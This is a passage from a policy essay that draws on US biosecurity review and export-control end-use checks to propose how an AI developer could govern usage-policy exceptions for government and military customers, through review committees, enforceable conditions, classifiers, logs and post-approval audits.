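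In January 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, proposed an overhaul in a draft with 13 recommendations, including clearer definitions and a wider range of agents (Congressional Research Service, 2023). In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that merged the DURC and P3CO reviews and covered more research. Universities had a year to prepare, and COGR, an association of research universities, worked with biosafety professionals on how to implement the policy.

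The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy after universities had written procedures to comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

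The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. A project that might turn out to be such research goes through four steps:

- The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could fall under the ban.
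- A university committee of at least five members, none with a conflict of interest in the project, analyses the risks and benefits and writes a mitigation plan with the researcher.
- A single independent federal body sends the funding agency a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 for emergencies and national security.
- The funding agency decides.

The policy is not entirely clear on whether an agency may fund a project after the federal body has advised against it. One passage requires the body's review and recommendation before funding, while another describes the recommendation as something "to inform" the agency's decision. The policy also describes no way for the researcher to appeal.

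This policy is in force as of December 2026, but parts of it may not be working yet. Agencies had until 18 October to create the federal review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps already identified projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed those projects as paused.

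### Work that nobody flagged

GAO judges the oversight of rare but serious dangers by five elements: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, expertise, independence and the authority to enforce decisions. It found that P3CO fell short on the first, because the departmental group could review only what a funding agency chose to refer. Agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but HHS never defined the phrase. An expert told GAO that it could mean either more likely than not or certain. NIH officials called the criteria clear, but the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance on applying them.

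NIH had referred three proposals by September 2022 and four by July 2025. GAO reported that NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving agents on the DURC list in a typical year. Most of that work would not create a pandemic pathogen, so hundreds of referrals would be surprising. Researchers could also remove the experiments that would have needed federal review, which may have made some projects safer without adding to the count. But we can't tell from four referrals whether researchers were dropping dangerous experiments or NIH was overlooking them.

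Lists can also omit new risks. In April 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of planned experiments that could enhance the COVID-19 virus because an official at the research institution volunteered the information. By November, CDC had added hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the original SARS virus to its list of controlled agents.

A year later, a team at Boston University posted a study of another hybrid, an early strain of the COVID-19 virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. It killed eight of ten mice. CDC's list did not cover the work because both parts came from the COVID-19 virus rather than the original SARS virus. Critics said the team had made a virus deadlier, since Omicron itself had killed none of the mice. The university said the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain, which had killed all of them. The university's biosafety committee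 and the city's health commission had approved the experiment. An official at the NIH institute that had funded some of the tools said the grant applications had not described the experiment.

A definition can exclude work from review in the same way. NIH kept a grant to the research group EcoHealth Alliance outside P3CO because nobody had shown that the bat coronaviruses in question infected humans. NIH saw a risk when the group's routine second-year progress report described new hybrids that the researchers had already built. It then required, as a condition of the grant, that work stop if the altered viruses grew more than a set amount.

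An AI developer can expect the same problem with uses that nobody recognises as needing an exception. A police force might buy a model for "document analysis" and then load six months of phone records into it. The account manager who hears about this could lose a commission by reporting it, and the analysts may sincerely believe that phone records count as documents.

As a partial remedy, the July policy lets the federal body audit a random sample of researchers' statements that their projects needed no review, up to 25% each year. A developer could similarly require every state customer, and the account manager, to declare in writing each year that the planned uses stay within the usage policy. A reviewer outside sales would then check a random quarter of the declarations. The developer should commit to a fixed share, because "up to 25%" would allow it to check none. If a customer made the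 same false declaration every year, the reviewer would have about a 58% chance of selecting it at least once in three years, but might still not notice what was wrong.

The triggers for review should also describe what a use does to people. A trigger such as "builds a record of one person's movements" covers phone data, number plates and any later source, while "facial recognition" covers only one technology. The Boston dispute suggests that triggers should state the baseline a use is compared against, too. An agency may say that a model only speeds up what its analysts already do by hand, even though the analysts covered 20 suspects a year and the model will cover 20,000 people.

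### Reviewers without names

HHS published which disciplines its P3CO group should include, but not its members' names or qualifications. GAO could not tell whether the group had the expertise it needed. The chair said the secrecy protected the members, and officials said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. HHS also did not publish how the group applied its criteria, saying that disclosure could expose researchers' ideas and discourage frank discussion.

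These concerns are real but don't justify withholding everything. A department can publish its reviewers' fields and experience without publishing their names, and can explain how it weighs a laboratory's safety record without discussing a particular proposal. GAO recommended roughly this in 2023, and HHS had not done it by December 2025. Some officials at CDC and at the HHS office that coordinates the reviews supported publishing more, including how many projects their agencies had turned down because of the risks.

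The July policy goes further and requires the new federal body to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Outsiders can check that claim if they know who the members are, but not if they know only the members' disciplines. A developer's reviewers might face threats too, from people angry about a surveillance contract, and foreign intelligence services might target those with clearances. The developer could publish its committee members' names but not who handled which request or how each member voted. If even that is too dangerous, it should publish each member's expertise, past government employers and financial interest in the company, and let an outside auditor verify those details.

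### Committees that gain from a yes

Members of a university committee work for the institution that receives the grant. The July policy bars them from having conflicts of interest in the research they review, but it can't remove their employer's interest in the money. NSABB is stricter in its own meetings, where members must withdraw from the discussion and leave if an issue could affect their interests, or appear to, according to the minutes of NSABB (2023).

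Having a conflicted member leave the room works when the other members have no conflict. At an AI company that pays its staff partly in shares, the salesperson, the lawyer and the safety researcher all gain when the company grows, so applying NSABB's rule strictly would exclude all of them. The developer can reduce the pressure by not letting managers who sell to governments decide reviewers' pay or promotion, but only outside members can vote without a stake in the company.

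White House guidance from 2017 suggested that departments put these reviews in offices that do not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the research. Likewise, the chair of a developer's committee should not report to the head of government sales, and should preferably answer to the board.

Evidence that money distorted decisions is weaker than evidence that work went unflagged. GAO did not list independence among P3CO's shortcomings, and the two NIH grants that went ahead carried terms consistent with the group's advice. Still, a committee's bias towards approval would be hard to detect, because the committee could always explain its few refusals by saying that applicants had been careful.

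Expertise also varies. A biosafety specialist told an NSABB listening session in 2022 that laboratories' safety practices differ widely and that outsiders could not tell how the federal group judged them. In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy, *Request for Comment*, that would strengthen the role of institutional biosafety committees. A developer's gaps will be different, since it has plenty of people who understand the model but perhaps nobody who has supervised a wiretap. If it has four employees with security clearances and three of them manage the government's account, the fourth may end up deciding alone.

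### The scientists' objections

Few of the scientists who object to the July policy oppose review itself. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) praised the advisory board's work in *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023). But in July 2026 the society warned that the new policy's broad categories would hamper the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

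Delay is the easiest harm to see. Forty projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold after the new policy came out, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Some suspended antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it. That makes it an odd disease to dominate a list meant to prevent the next pandemic, though some of the pauses may have been reasonable, because making tuberculosis drug-resistant in a laboratory is risky.

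Vague wording can also deter work that nobody has suspended. The article on 虎嗅网 quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, saying that the policy was meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, thought it could be too lax or too strict. A scientist who can't tell whether the policy allows an experiment may choose another subject, and no committee will have a record of that decision.

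Some lists are deliberately narrow. CDC left the ordinary COVID-19 virus off its list of controlled agents because listing it would have required every hospital laboratory that found it in a patient to file a report. The law let CDC exempt laboratories for at most 60 days, and the pandemic had already lasted more than two years.

A developer that sends every government request to its committee would have the same trouble. Its few reviewers would spend their time on requests about maintenance manuals, delaying urgent ones like the kidnapping case. The July policy's definition of "potential" is a useful model for the threshold. Under that definition, a project has the potential for a dangerous result if people with the relevant expertise would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The developer should add worked examples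 of uses on each side of the line, because reasonable people can disagree about what counts as "non-trivial".

### Four places to put the decision

A developer can leave the decision with its own staff, add outsiders who hold security clearances, give a board or trust a veto, or set up a shared body with other developers. The table describes how each would usually work.

| Design | Who can block | Who can appeal | Conflicts of interest | What secrecy costs |
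|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | The committee, unless the chief executive overrules it | Sales staff or the customer, to the chief executive | Every member works for the seller, and many own shares | Little for the review, but outsiders must take its decisions on trust |
| Committee with cleared outside members | The outsiders, if approval needs one of their votes | The customer or a dissenting member, to directors who are not executives | Outsiders can do without shares, but many cleared people used to work for the customer | Outsiders can't explain a classified decision, and the government controls their clearances |
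| Board or trust with a veto | A majority of directors or trustees | Usually nobody, since no one sits above them | Directors have duties to the company; trustees can have no financial stake | Members without clearances vote on a summary |
| Body shared by several developers | The body, if its members agree to be bound | A developer or customer, to a separate panel | One sale matters less, but the developers pay for the body | More people see each secret, and a customer may refuse to share it |

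An internal committee decides quickly and knows the model, but the chief executive can overrule it within hours of a call from a minister. The committee may also learn to approve whatever it expects the chief executive to approve anyway, so the company never has to record that it overruled the committee.

Outside members with clearances are harder to pressure, but a government usually decides who may see its secrets, so a state customer can influence who reviews its request by delaying a clearance or restricting access to a programme. Many people who already hold clearances are former officials who know the work well and may hope to return to it. A developer could bar people from reviewing requests from any agency that employed them in the past three years. It should also keep at least one member who sees only the unclassified description, since that member will notice when the description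 has too little detail to be meaningful.

A veto held by a board or trust suits rare, important decisions, such as the first exception of its kind or an appeal. It works poorly for requests that arrive every fortnight, because directors who meet a few times a year would either delay every decision or approve whatever staff recommended.

A shared body would help most with the shortage of cleared reviewers, because five developers could use the same ten people. It would also stop an agency from hinting to one company that a rival had already agreed. The single federal body in the July policy is a close model, since it serves every agency that funds life-science research, but it has no published record of decisions to learn from. Developers would also face the antitrust risk of competitors agreeing on what to refuse. A safer version of the shared body would assess the risks and the customer's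 record, and leave each company to decide for itself.

Governments will object to every design that involves outsiders. They may ask why an elected minister should answer to a retired judge picked by a company if the minister shouldn't have to answer to the company itself. The judge, like the company, decides only whether to supply the model, but explaining this won't stop an impatient customer from leaving. A developer should therefore send each request to one committee with one deadline, rather than through several bodies in turn.

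### Bodies that companies have set up

No large developer has published a procedure in which a standing body with outside members decides on exceptions for individual government customers, but several companies have set up bodies that do part of this work.

Microsoft has an internal process for reviewing "sensitive uses" of its AI. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply a California police force with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras, because the system would have led officers to stop too many innocent women and people from minorities. So a company's own staff can turn down a police contract, at least when the likely failure is easy to describe.

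Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that could only advise. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The members had to resign to influence the outcome, and they could do that only once.

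Anthropic and OpenAI have each given an oversight body real power, but neither company described that body as reviewing individual government contracts. Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its board, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In 2024, OpenAI gave a safety committee of its board the authority to delay the release of a model. In 2025, Anthropic also set up a council of former senators and senior officials to advise it on national security work, but part of that council's job was to help the government find more uses for AI.

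Meta has gone furthest in letting outsiders decide individual cases. It pays for its Oversight Board through a separate trust and must follow the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The board's advice on wider policy isn't binding. Exceptions could work the same way, with outsiders ruling on single requests while the developer keeps control of the usage policy. Unlike the Oversight Board, though, a committee that reviews intelligence work often couldn't publish the case or the reasons for its decision.

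### Who may refuse and who may approve

The most workable choice for a large developer is a committee of three employees and two outsiders with security clearances. The employees could be a safety researcher as chair, the engineer who tested the model on the requested task, and a lawyer from outside the sales team. One outsider should know the customer's kind of work, and the other, such as a former judge or data-protection official, should know how that work affects people. Approval would need three votes, including at least one outsider's.

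The chief executive should be free to refuse an exception that the committee has approved, but not to approve one that it has refused. Only non-executive directors should be able to reverse a refusal, and they should have to give written reasons. These rules deliberately make refusing easier than approving, because the customer and the sales staff press for approval and the company has a financial incentive to grant it.

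Outsiders may refuse too many exceptions, because they lose nothing when a trafficking case goes unsolved for lack of a tool but would share the blame for a scandal. Such a committee could hold back police work, as critics fear the July policy will hold back biology. The customer should therefore have one appeal to the same directors, limited to claims that the committee misread the file or that the facts have changed. A committee member who thinks an approved exception is dangerous should have the same right of appeal, and the exception should not start until the directors have answered. Both appeals can fit into the ten days the review timetable allows for disagreements.

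The outsiders also need protection from the company. A fixed fee and a single three-year term would mean they don't have to please the chief executive to be reappointed, and only the board should be able to dismiss them early. A small developer with two government customers can't support all this, but it could retain one outsider with a security clearance, require that person's agreement to every exception, and refuse requests that the person isn't allowed to see.

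Suppose an intelligence agency offers $50 million a year for an exception, and the committee votes 3 to 2 in favour, with both outside members, who have no stake in the company, voting against. The request fails. If the chief executive still wants the contract, the directors can approve it, but they have to explain in writing why the outside members were wrong.

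## Setting conditions the developer can enforce

Reviewers often approve a risky request because its conditions seem to make it safe. US export officials have long done this. In January 2004 GAO reported on 7,680 licences the Commerce Department had approved over three years for dual-use exports to "countries of concern", including China, India and Russia. Officials had attached conditions to 99 percent of them. A senior Commerce official said that conditions eased worries that might otherwise have led officials to refuse a licence. After shipment, Commerce checked 428 of the licences, about 6 percent.

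Even in those checks, US officials often ignored the conditions. GAO visited or spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia. Nine said that US officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them, and only five had a copy. When GAO asked one Indian company for its licence conditions, the company produced the sales contract. Across the 428 checks, inspectors gave 62 favourable ratings without seeing the goods.

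Commerce objected that GAO expected too much of these checks, and inspectors did concentrate on the most sensitive technologies. The figures are also more than 20 years old, but the problem is still relevant. If officials approved an export because of a condition and nobody knows whether the buyer is meeting it, the original concern remains and the goods have already shipped.

Some conditions were also harder to check than others. Of the 26 inspectors who answered GAO's survey, about two-thirds found it easy to assess conditions on computers and machine tools, but about three-quarters did not find it easy to assess conditions on toxic chemicals, pathogens or information systems, including software. An AI model is software, and a user can put it to a new use without physically moving anything.

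Before relying on a condition, a developer should ask who would notice a breach and who could stop it. If no one but the customer could do either, the committee should judge the request as though it had only the customer's promise to comply.

### Limits on users and safeguards

A capped list of named users keeps an exception from spreading through an agency. The developer ties each login to a person, and the system blocks everyone else. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says that 3 million people use that Pentagon platform, so an exception for "the Department" could reach far more people than the exception for the anti-trafficking unit, which would cover 30 analysts.

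This condition fails when an analyst runs searches for a colleague in another office, or when a program uses one login to send thousands of queries a day. A cap on queries per user deals with the program. Searches run for a colleague are harder to detect, because they look much like the analyst's own searches in a busy month.

The developer can also loosen safeguards only for the excepted use. The 30 analysts would get an account in which the model links suspects to addresses, while the rest of the police force stays on the ordinary version. This stops other officers from using the looser setting, but it doesn't restrict what an analyst uses it for, so an analyst may be able to trace a journalist as easily as a trafficker.

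Changing a model's settings is usually better than training a separate model, which needs its own tests and which the developer can't take back once the customer has a copy. The developer also has to keep control of the settings, because a customer that can have them changed on request can widen its own exception. For example, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

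### Hosting, classifiers and logs

Many of the other conditions depend on who hosts the model. A developer that runs the service can turn away unlisted users, keep logs and cut off access on a set date, but if the customer runs a copy on its own machines, the customer's administrators control all of this.

The developer's control depends on who operates the software around the model and who can read its records. Cloud hosting alone does not provide that control. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partners' platforms, yet *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes its usage policy as a "purely contractual limit".

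Customers have good reasons to want their own copy of the model. A ship may lose its connection, and an intelligence service may not want a company's staff to see its queries. A developer that agrees to provide a copy should assume it will learn of a breach of its conditions only from the customer, a leak or the press, and should approve fewer kinds of use.

A classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks or flags anything in a forbidden category. The developer can tune one to fit the terms of an exception. For the anti-trafficking unit, it could allow searches that carry a court-order number and block searches that include facial images. It would catch careless mistakes and crude misuse, but it can check only the text and files it receives. An analyst can enter a genuine order number and search for someone the order doesn't name. A spreadsheet of phone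 locations may look the same whether the police obtained it under a warrant or bought it from a broker.

The harder problem is agreeing on what the classifier should block. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, imagining how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer might read OpenAI's ban on tracking and monitoring Americans. The lawyer would argue that both words imply persistence, so the ban doesn't cover a single search for everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York. An engineer building a classifier would probably flag that search as surveillance, and the lawyer would then object that the product had refused permitted work.

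An any-lawful-use clause makes this dispute worse. thezvi reports that people on both sides of Anthropic's negotiations believed such a clause would make it unlawful for a developer to build safeguards that refuse lawful requests, though thezvi doesn't vouch for that reading. A developer can avoid the question by writing into the exception what the classifier may block and attaching a few dozen examples that both sides have marked as allowed or forbidden. In doubtful cases, the classifier can flag the query without blocking it.

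Logs prevent nothing by themselves, but most other conditions depend on them. The parties have three choices of who holds them:

- If the developer holds the logs, it can read them without asking. It also acquires a record of whom the police are investigating, which a foreign intelligence service would love to steal.
- If the customer holds them, its secrets stay at home, but it can delay, edit or refuse access.
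- If a third party holds them, neither side can quietly change the record. Someone has to find, pay and perhaps obtain clearances for a custodian that both sides trust.

For an exception covering ordinary police work, the developer can usually hold the logs, as long as only a few of its staff can open them. For classified work, it is probably best for the customer to keep one copy and a custodian with security clearance to keep a sealed copy, opening it only when agreed events occur. The contract has to name those events, because a sealed copy is of little use if no one has the right to open it.

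### What happens after the model answers

Other conditions concern what people do with a model's output, which the developer sees much less of. A requirement for human approval, for example, is meant to stop an agency from acting on the output automatically. The developer can build this step into its software, so that a list of suspects stays locked until a named officer records a reason for releasing it. The record shows that someone completed the step, but not that the officer thought about the decision. An officer who releases 400 names in an hour almost certainly hasn't thought about each one.

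Loose wording can also make the requirement meaningless. According to thezvi, the Pentagon offered Anthropic a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and of the ability to override or disable the system, qualified by the words "as appropriate". If the Pentagon decided that an override was inappropriate, say because an enemy might seize it, it would not have to provide one. A better clause specifies the decision and the rank of the person who must make it.

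A ban on onward transfer is the hardest condition to enforce technically. The developer can disable bulk downloads and refuse logins from outside the unit, but an analyst can still retype a name into an email. Export officials had the same problem when an Indian company imported thermal cameras and sold them to other firms. The Commerce Department visited the importer's headquarters and had to rely on its account of what the buyers were doing. GAO found that 104 of the 428 checks took place at an importer's office rather than the end user's.

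The prosecutor who receives the anti-trafficking unit's reports is in the same position as the camera buyers and may never have seen the exception. GAO recommended that exporters give end users the licence conditions in writing, and a developer can easily do the same by having its software print the relevant limits on every report. This tells recipients the rules but doesn't stop a dishonest one from ignoring them, so a committee that would refuse a request if the results reached immigration officers should not rely on this condition alone to approve it.

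Automatic expiry is probably the most dependable condition on the list if the developer runs the service. Access ends on the agreed date unless someone extends it, even if the company is distracted or timid. A model on the customer's own machines keeps running after that date. Expiry also doesn't delete reports the unit has already saved, so the contract should specify whether the unit must delete them.

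### OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon

OpenAI has described the most ambitious combination of these conditions for military work. When it announced its Pentagon agreement, it said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it operates and updates. Engineers with security clearances would help the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI said it would not supply models without safeguards or put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. It claimed this design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines.

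Cloud hosting rules out some weapons. A drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link needs a model on board, and OpenAI isn't supplying one for that. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons require edge deployment, which is doubtful because a model in a data centre could choose a target from video and send the coordinates to a missile battery. thezvi reports that Anthropic gave the cloud-only limit little weight because it expected any such use to run in the cloud anyway.

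The claim that OpenAI can verify the red lines is also too broad. Even if its classifiers checked every prompt and answer, and its cleared staff saw every alert, OpenAI would still lack many of the facts that the contract's limits depend on.

| Red line | What OpenAI could see | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Requests to build profiles, or one query repeated for thousands of names | Whether the people are Americans, where the data came from and what the search was for |
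| Directing autonomous weapons | Requests to select targets or recommend a strike | Whether a person made the final decision, and whether any rule required one |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Scores or recommendations about individuals | Whether an official weighed the recommendation or just passed it on |

OpenAI could therefore detect suspicious patterns, which is more than Anthropic could do with Claude Gov. But OpenAI would often need facts from the Pentagon to establish that a breach had occurred. An analyst on a classified network may not be allowed to tell even a cleared OpenAI engineer where a list of names came from, because a clearance does not entitle its holder to see every secret.

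The cleared staff also both help the customer use the system and monitor its use, and these two jobs conflict. The amendment of 27 February that The Intercept obtained provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system, and allows the engineers to be deployed to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer deployed to a command depends on its goodwill and wants the system to succeed. If the engineer sees something worrying, most colleagues at OpenAI lack the clearance to hear about it. A developer should assign monitoring to people who don't also support the customer, and name a cleared executive to whom they can report without the customer's permission.

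OpenAI may have arranged all this. Its published clauses limit use but don't cover who runs the safeguards, who holds the logs or what the cleared researchers may see. The amendment's blacked-out section on system oversight might cover those points. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so its absence doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms.

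OpenAI presented its safeguards as an improvement on Anthropic's earlier contract. thezvi disputed this, writing that Claude Gov had classifiers able to refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Claude Gov's monitoring could not intervene and that Anthropic could not view prompts. The court relied on evidence that the government had not rebutted, so its version deserves more weight than a commentator's unnamed sources. If OpenAI has described its own system accurately, it does have more technical control than Anthropic had.

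### A duty to answer questions

When the developer can't see a fact, it can require the customer to disclose it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft require the customer to "cooperate with reasonable requests for information" to support compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify how the customer is using the service. An agency that has agreed to such a clause can't treat these questions as interference.

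The clause is useful, but it sets no deadline, names nobody who must reply and doesn't define a reasonable request. An agency could answer a detailed question about location data with "all use complies with the policy". For an exception, the developer should ask for more. It could require a named official to reply within ten working days and produce specified records, such as the court orders behind a sample of queries. Classified answers would go to a reviewer with a security clearance. The developer should put these requirements in the agency's order, because GSA's new clause overrides conflicting vendor terms.

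A customer can still lie, so the duty to answer works best when the developer has its own records to check the answer against. If the logs show 900 searches and the police produce 40 court orders, the reviewer can ask about the difference. On a network where the developer can't see any usage, it has no way to check the answer.

Anthropic's terms are less clear about what happens if the answer points to a breach. One provision lets Anthropic suspend or end a customer's access for a breach immediately, on notice, as far as the law permits. Another, on disputes with federal agencies, requires Anthropic to keep performing until any claim is finally resolved and to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, who works for the government. An agency that denies the breach can argue that Anthropic must keep providing Claude for the months or years the dispute lasts.

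A developer can reduce this problem by making the exception a separate permission in the contract. If the police force breaks a condition, its analysts lose the ability to trace suspects but can still use the model for translation and paperwork. The force may still object, but it has less to lose by waiting, and the developer doesn't have to withdraw the whole service over one disputed search.

### The risk of interrupting an operation

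A developer that can stop misuse can also stop permitted work, perhaps by mistake and at a critical moment. A false alarm from a classifier might delay a detective by an hour, but an account suspension during a missile attack could kill people. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this concern when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion.

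The Pentagon's choices suggest that the conflict is negotiable. It excluded Anthropic, which could not interfere with a deployed model, and signed with OpenAI, which says it runs and updates its safeguards itself. On that description, OpenAI could interrupt an operation more easily than Anthropic could. Google seems to have accepted the opposite terms. According to Tom's Hardware, its contract denies it any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". The Pentagon may tolerate a supplier's control when it trusts the supplier, although the blacked-out section could restrict OpenAI in ways that outsiders can't see.

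The developer and the customer can make the developer's control more predictable by agreeing in advance on the events that allow it to suspend access. The best triggers are facts that both sides can read from the same record, such as a login by someone who isn't on the list. "Suspected misuse" is a poor trigger because it leaves the decision to the developer's judgement, which is what a commander fears. But if the list of triggers is closed and the customer finds a harmful use that nobody foresaw, the developer has to keep serving the customer until the two sides agree on a new trigger or the exception expires. A developer that accepts a closed list should therefore insist on a short exception.

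Notice periods give the customer time to switch to another tool. They also let harmful use continue, and a customer acting in bad faith can use the time to finish the harmful work. The length of notice should therefore depend on how much the developer is switching off. The developer could block one analyst's account immediately, pause all use under the exception after 72 hours, and give several months' notice before ending the contract.

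Commanders would probably most like a promise that nothing will change during an operation. But "operation" is too open-ended a term, since a campaign against a terrorist group can last for twenty years. The contract could require a named commander to declare the start and end dates, with a limit of 14 days and a fresh declaration for any extension. Logging would continue throughout. Even then, the developer might watch a breach for two weeks and be unable to stop it. That may be tolerable when the model summarises intercepted messages. If a single wrong output could get someone killed, the committee should decide the request on the assumption that it will be unable to stop a breach during the operation.

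Freezing the model version addresses a different fear, that the developer will secretly add a new restriction. Bloomberg Government reported that at the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, the government warned of red lines hidden in the software that "the government isn't aware of". If the customer has a right to keep the version it tested, neither side has to rely on the other's good faith.

Freezing a model can delay repairs. The developer may know that the model confuses people with similar names and still have to wait for the customer to accept a repaired version. That wait can be long. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon made it available on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That was a first approval for unclassified work, so an update might go faster, but a developer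 shouldn't count on fixing a classified system within a week.

A sensible compromise is to freeze the model and the list of things its classifiers may block, while letting the developer make the classifiers better at detecting those things. The customer could test each improvement on the agreed examples before it goes live. Anthropic already does something similar for agencies that buy through Carahsoft. A change to its usage policy normally doesn't bind an agency until the agency's current order ends, unless the agency buys more services or the law requires the change.

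Suppose a navy has an exception to track the crews of smuggling boats, and the logs show that one analyst has been following a journalist's yacht. Under these terms, the developer can block that analyst's account within minutes, because following a person outside the approved cases is a listed trigger. The other analysts keep using the same model until the declared operation ends eight days later. If the commander ordered the tracking and hands the job to a second analyst, the developer can block that analyst's account too, but it must leave the rest of the operation running.

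## Checking how the model is used after approval

A developer that attaches conditions to an exception has to check whether the customer follows them. US export officials have made similar checks for decades, mostly by visiting buyers. In 2026, government auditors published two detailed accounts of how those checks go wrong.

### Three moments for a check

Suppose the Ohio company applies to sell its thermal camera to the mining firm in Kazakhstan. Officials can check the buyer at three moments:

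- Before the licence, they find out whether the mining firm exists, whether it ordered the camera and whether it has a use for one.
- After the licence but before shipment, they confirm that the order and the parties still match what they approved.
- After delivery, they visit the mine, look for the camera and ask what the firm does with it.

Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for defence articles, uses all three. BIS uses the first and the last. According to GAO's report on firearms licensing, BIS's guidance allows 14 days for a check before the licence, but BIS took 159 days on average to close one. The guidance allows 60 days for a check after delivery, and BIS took 91 on average. BIS couldn't readily tell whether officers were slow to visit or supervisors were slow to sign off, because its computer system doesn't record the date of the visit.

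An AI developer can run checks at the same three points. Before approval, it can call the police unit's commander on a number it found independently and confirm that the unit asked for the model. Before switching on access, it can compare the logins with the list of approved analysts and try a few forbidden tasks to see whether the safeguards still block them. After that, a developer that hosts the model can monitor its use more closely than the export official can monitor the camera's, because the developer's logs cover every working day, while the official sees the camera on only one afternoon.

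Reading those logs is harder than looking for a camera, though. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), which covers weapons that the US government supplies to other governments, describes officials matching equipment to serial numbers and inspecting the seals on missile containers. GAO found in 2022 that this monitoring wasn't designed to detect weapons used for the wrong purpose. By February 2025, a Pentagon tracker listed 158 possible violations of all kinds. Officials had learned of 12 from news reports or social media, and of 15 from the foreign governments themselves.

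Most serious breaches of an AI exception would involve using the model for a purpose the exception doesn't allow. For example, an analyst approved to search phone records for traffickers might use the same login and the same records to look up a journalist. An auditor who checked only that the software is where it should be would not detect this.

### Who visits the buyer

For Blue Lantern, State relies mainly on embassy staff. BIS prefers to use its own export control officers, who have experience in law enforcement or know the export rules well. But in October 2024 it had only 11 posts for them abroad. Where it has no officer, it can send a team of special agents from the United States for about two weeks, usually between May and September. If neither is available, it asks a diplomat to do the check as a "favor". Diplomats did about 7 percent of firearms checks in fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

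Some of those diplomats also had the job of promoting US exports, which conflicted with checking buyers. GAO found that officers of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, did 14 of the firearms checks. In 11 of them, the officer doing or assisting with the check was also responsible for recruiting local buyers to attend the SHOT Show, a large American gun trade fair. In two cases, the officer registered the buyer for the fair before finishing the check on that buyer.

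GAO didn't report that any of these buyers had misused a gun, and the 14 checks were only about 5 percent of the total. But in six countries the trade officers did every firearms check, so BIS had no other checks there to compare with theirs. On at least two other occasions, locally employed embassy staff broke BIS policy by doing a check alone, and the BIS and trade officials GAO spoke to hadn't known about it.

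An AI developer should send someone other than the account manager to check a police unit's usage logs, because the account manager would have to report a problem that might end the contract. This applies even if the account manager offers to check the logs during a monthly visit, which would save a trip, and probably knows the unit better than anyone.

*House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* (McClafferty and Mince, 2023) summarises a congressional committee's complaint that BIS officers needed the Chinese government's approval for a check in China and had to complete it within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, they had up to five years and much more discretion. A Chinese buyer who knew the rule could keep a machine on the factory floor for six months and then move it to a weapons laboratory.

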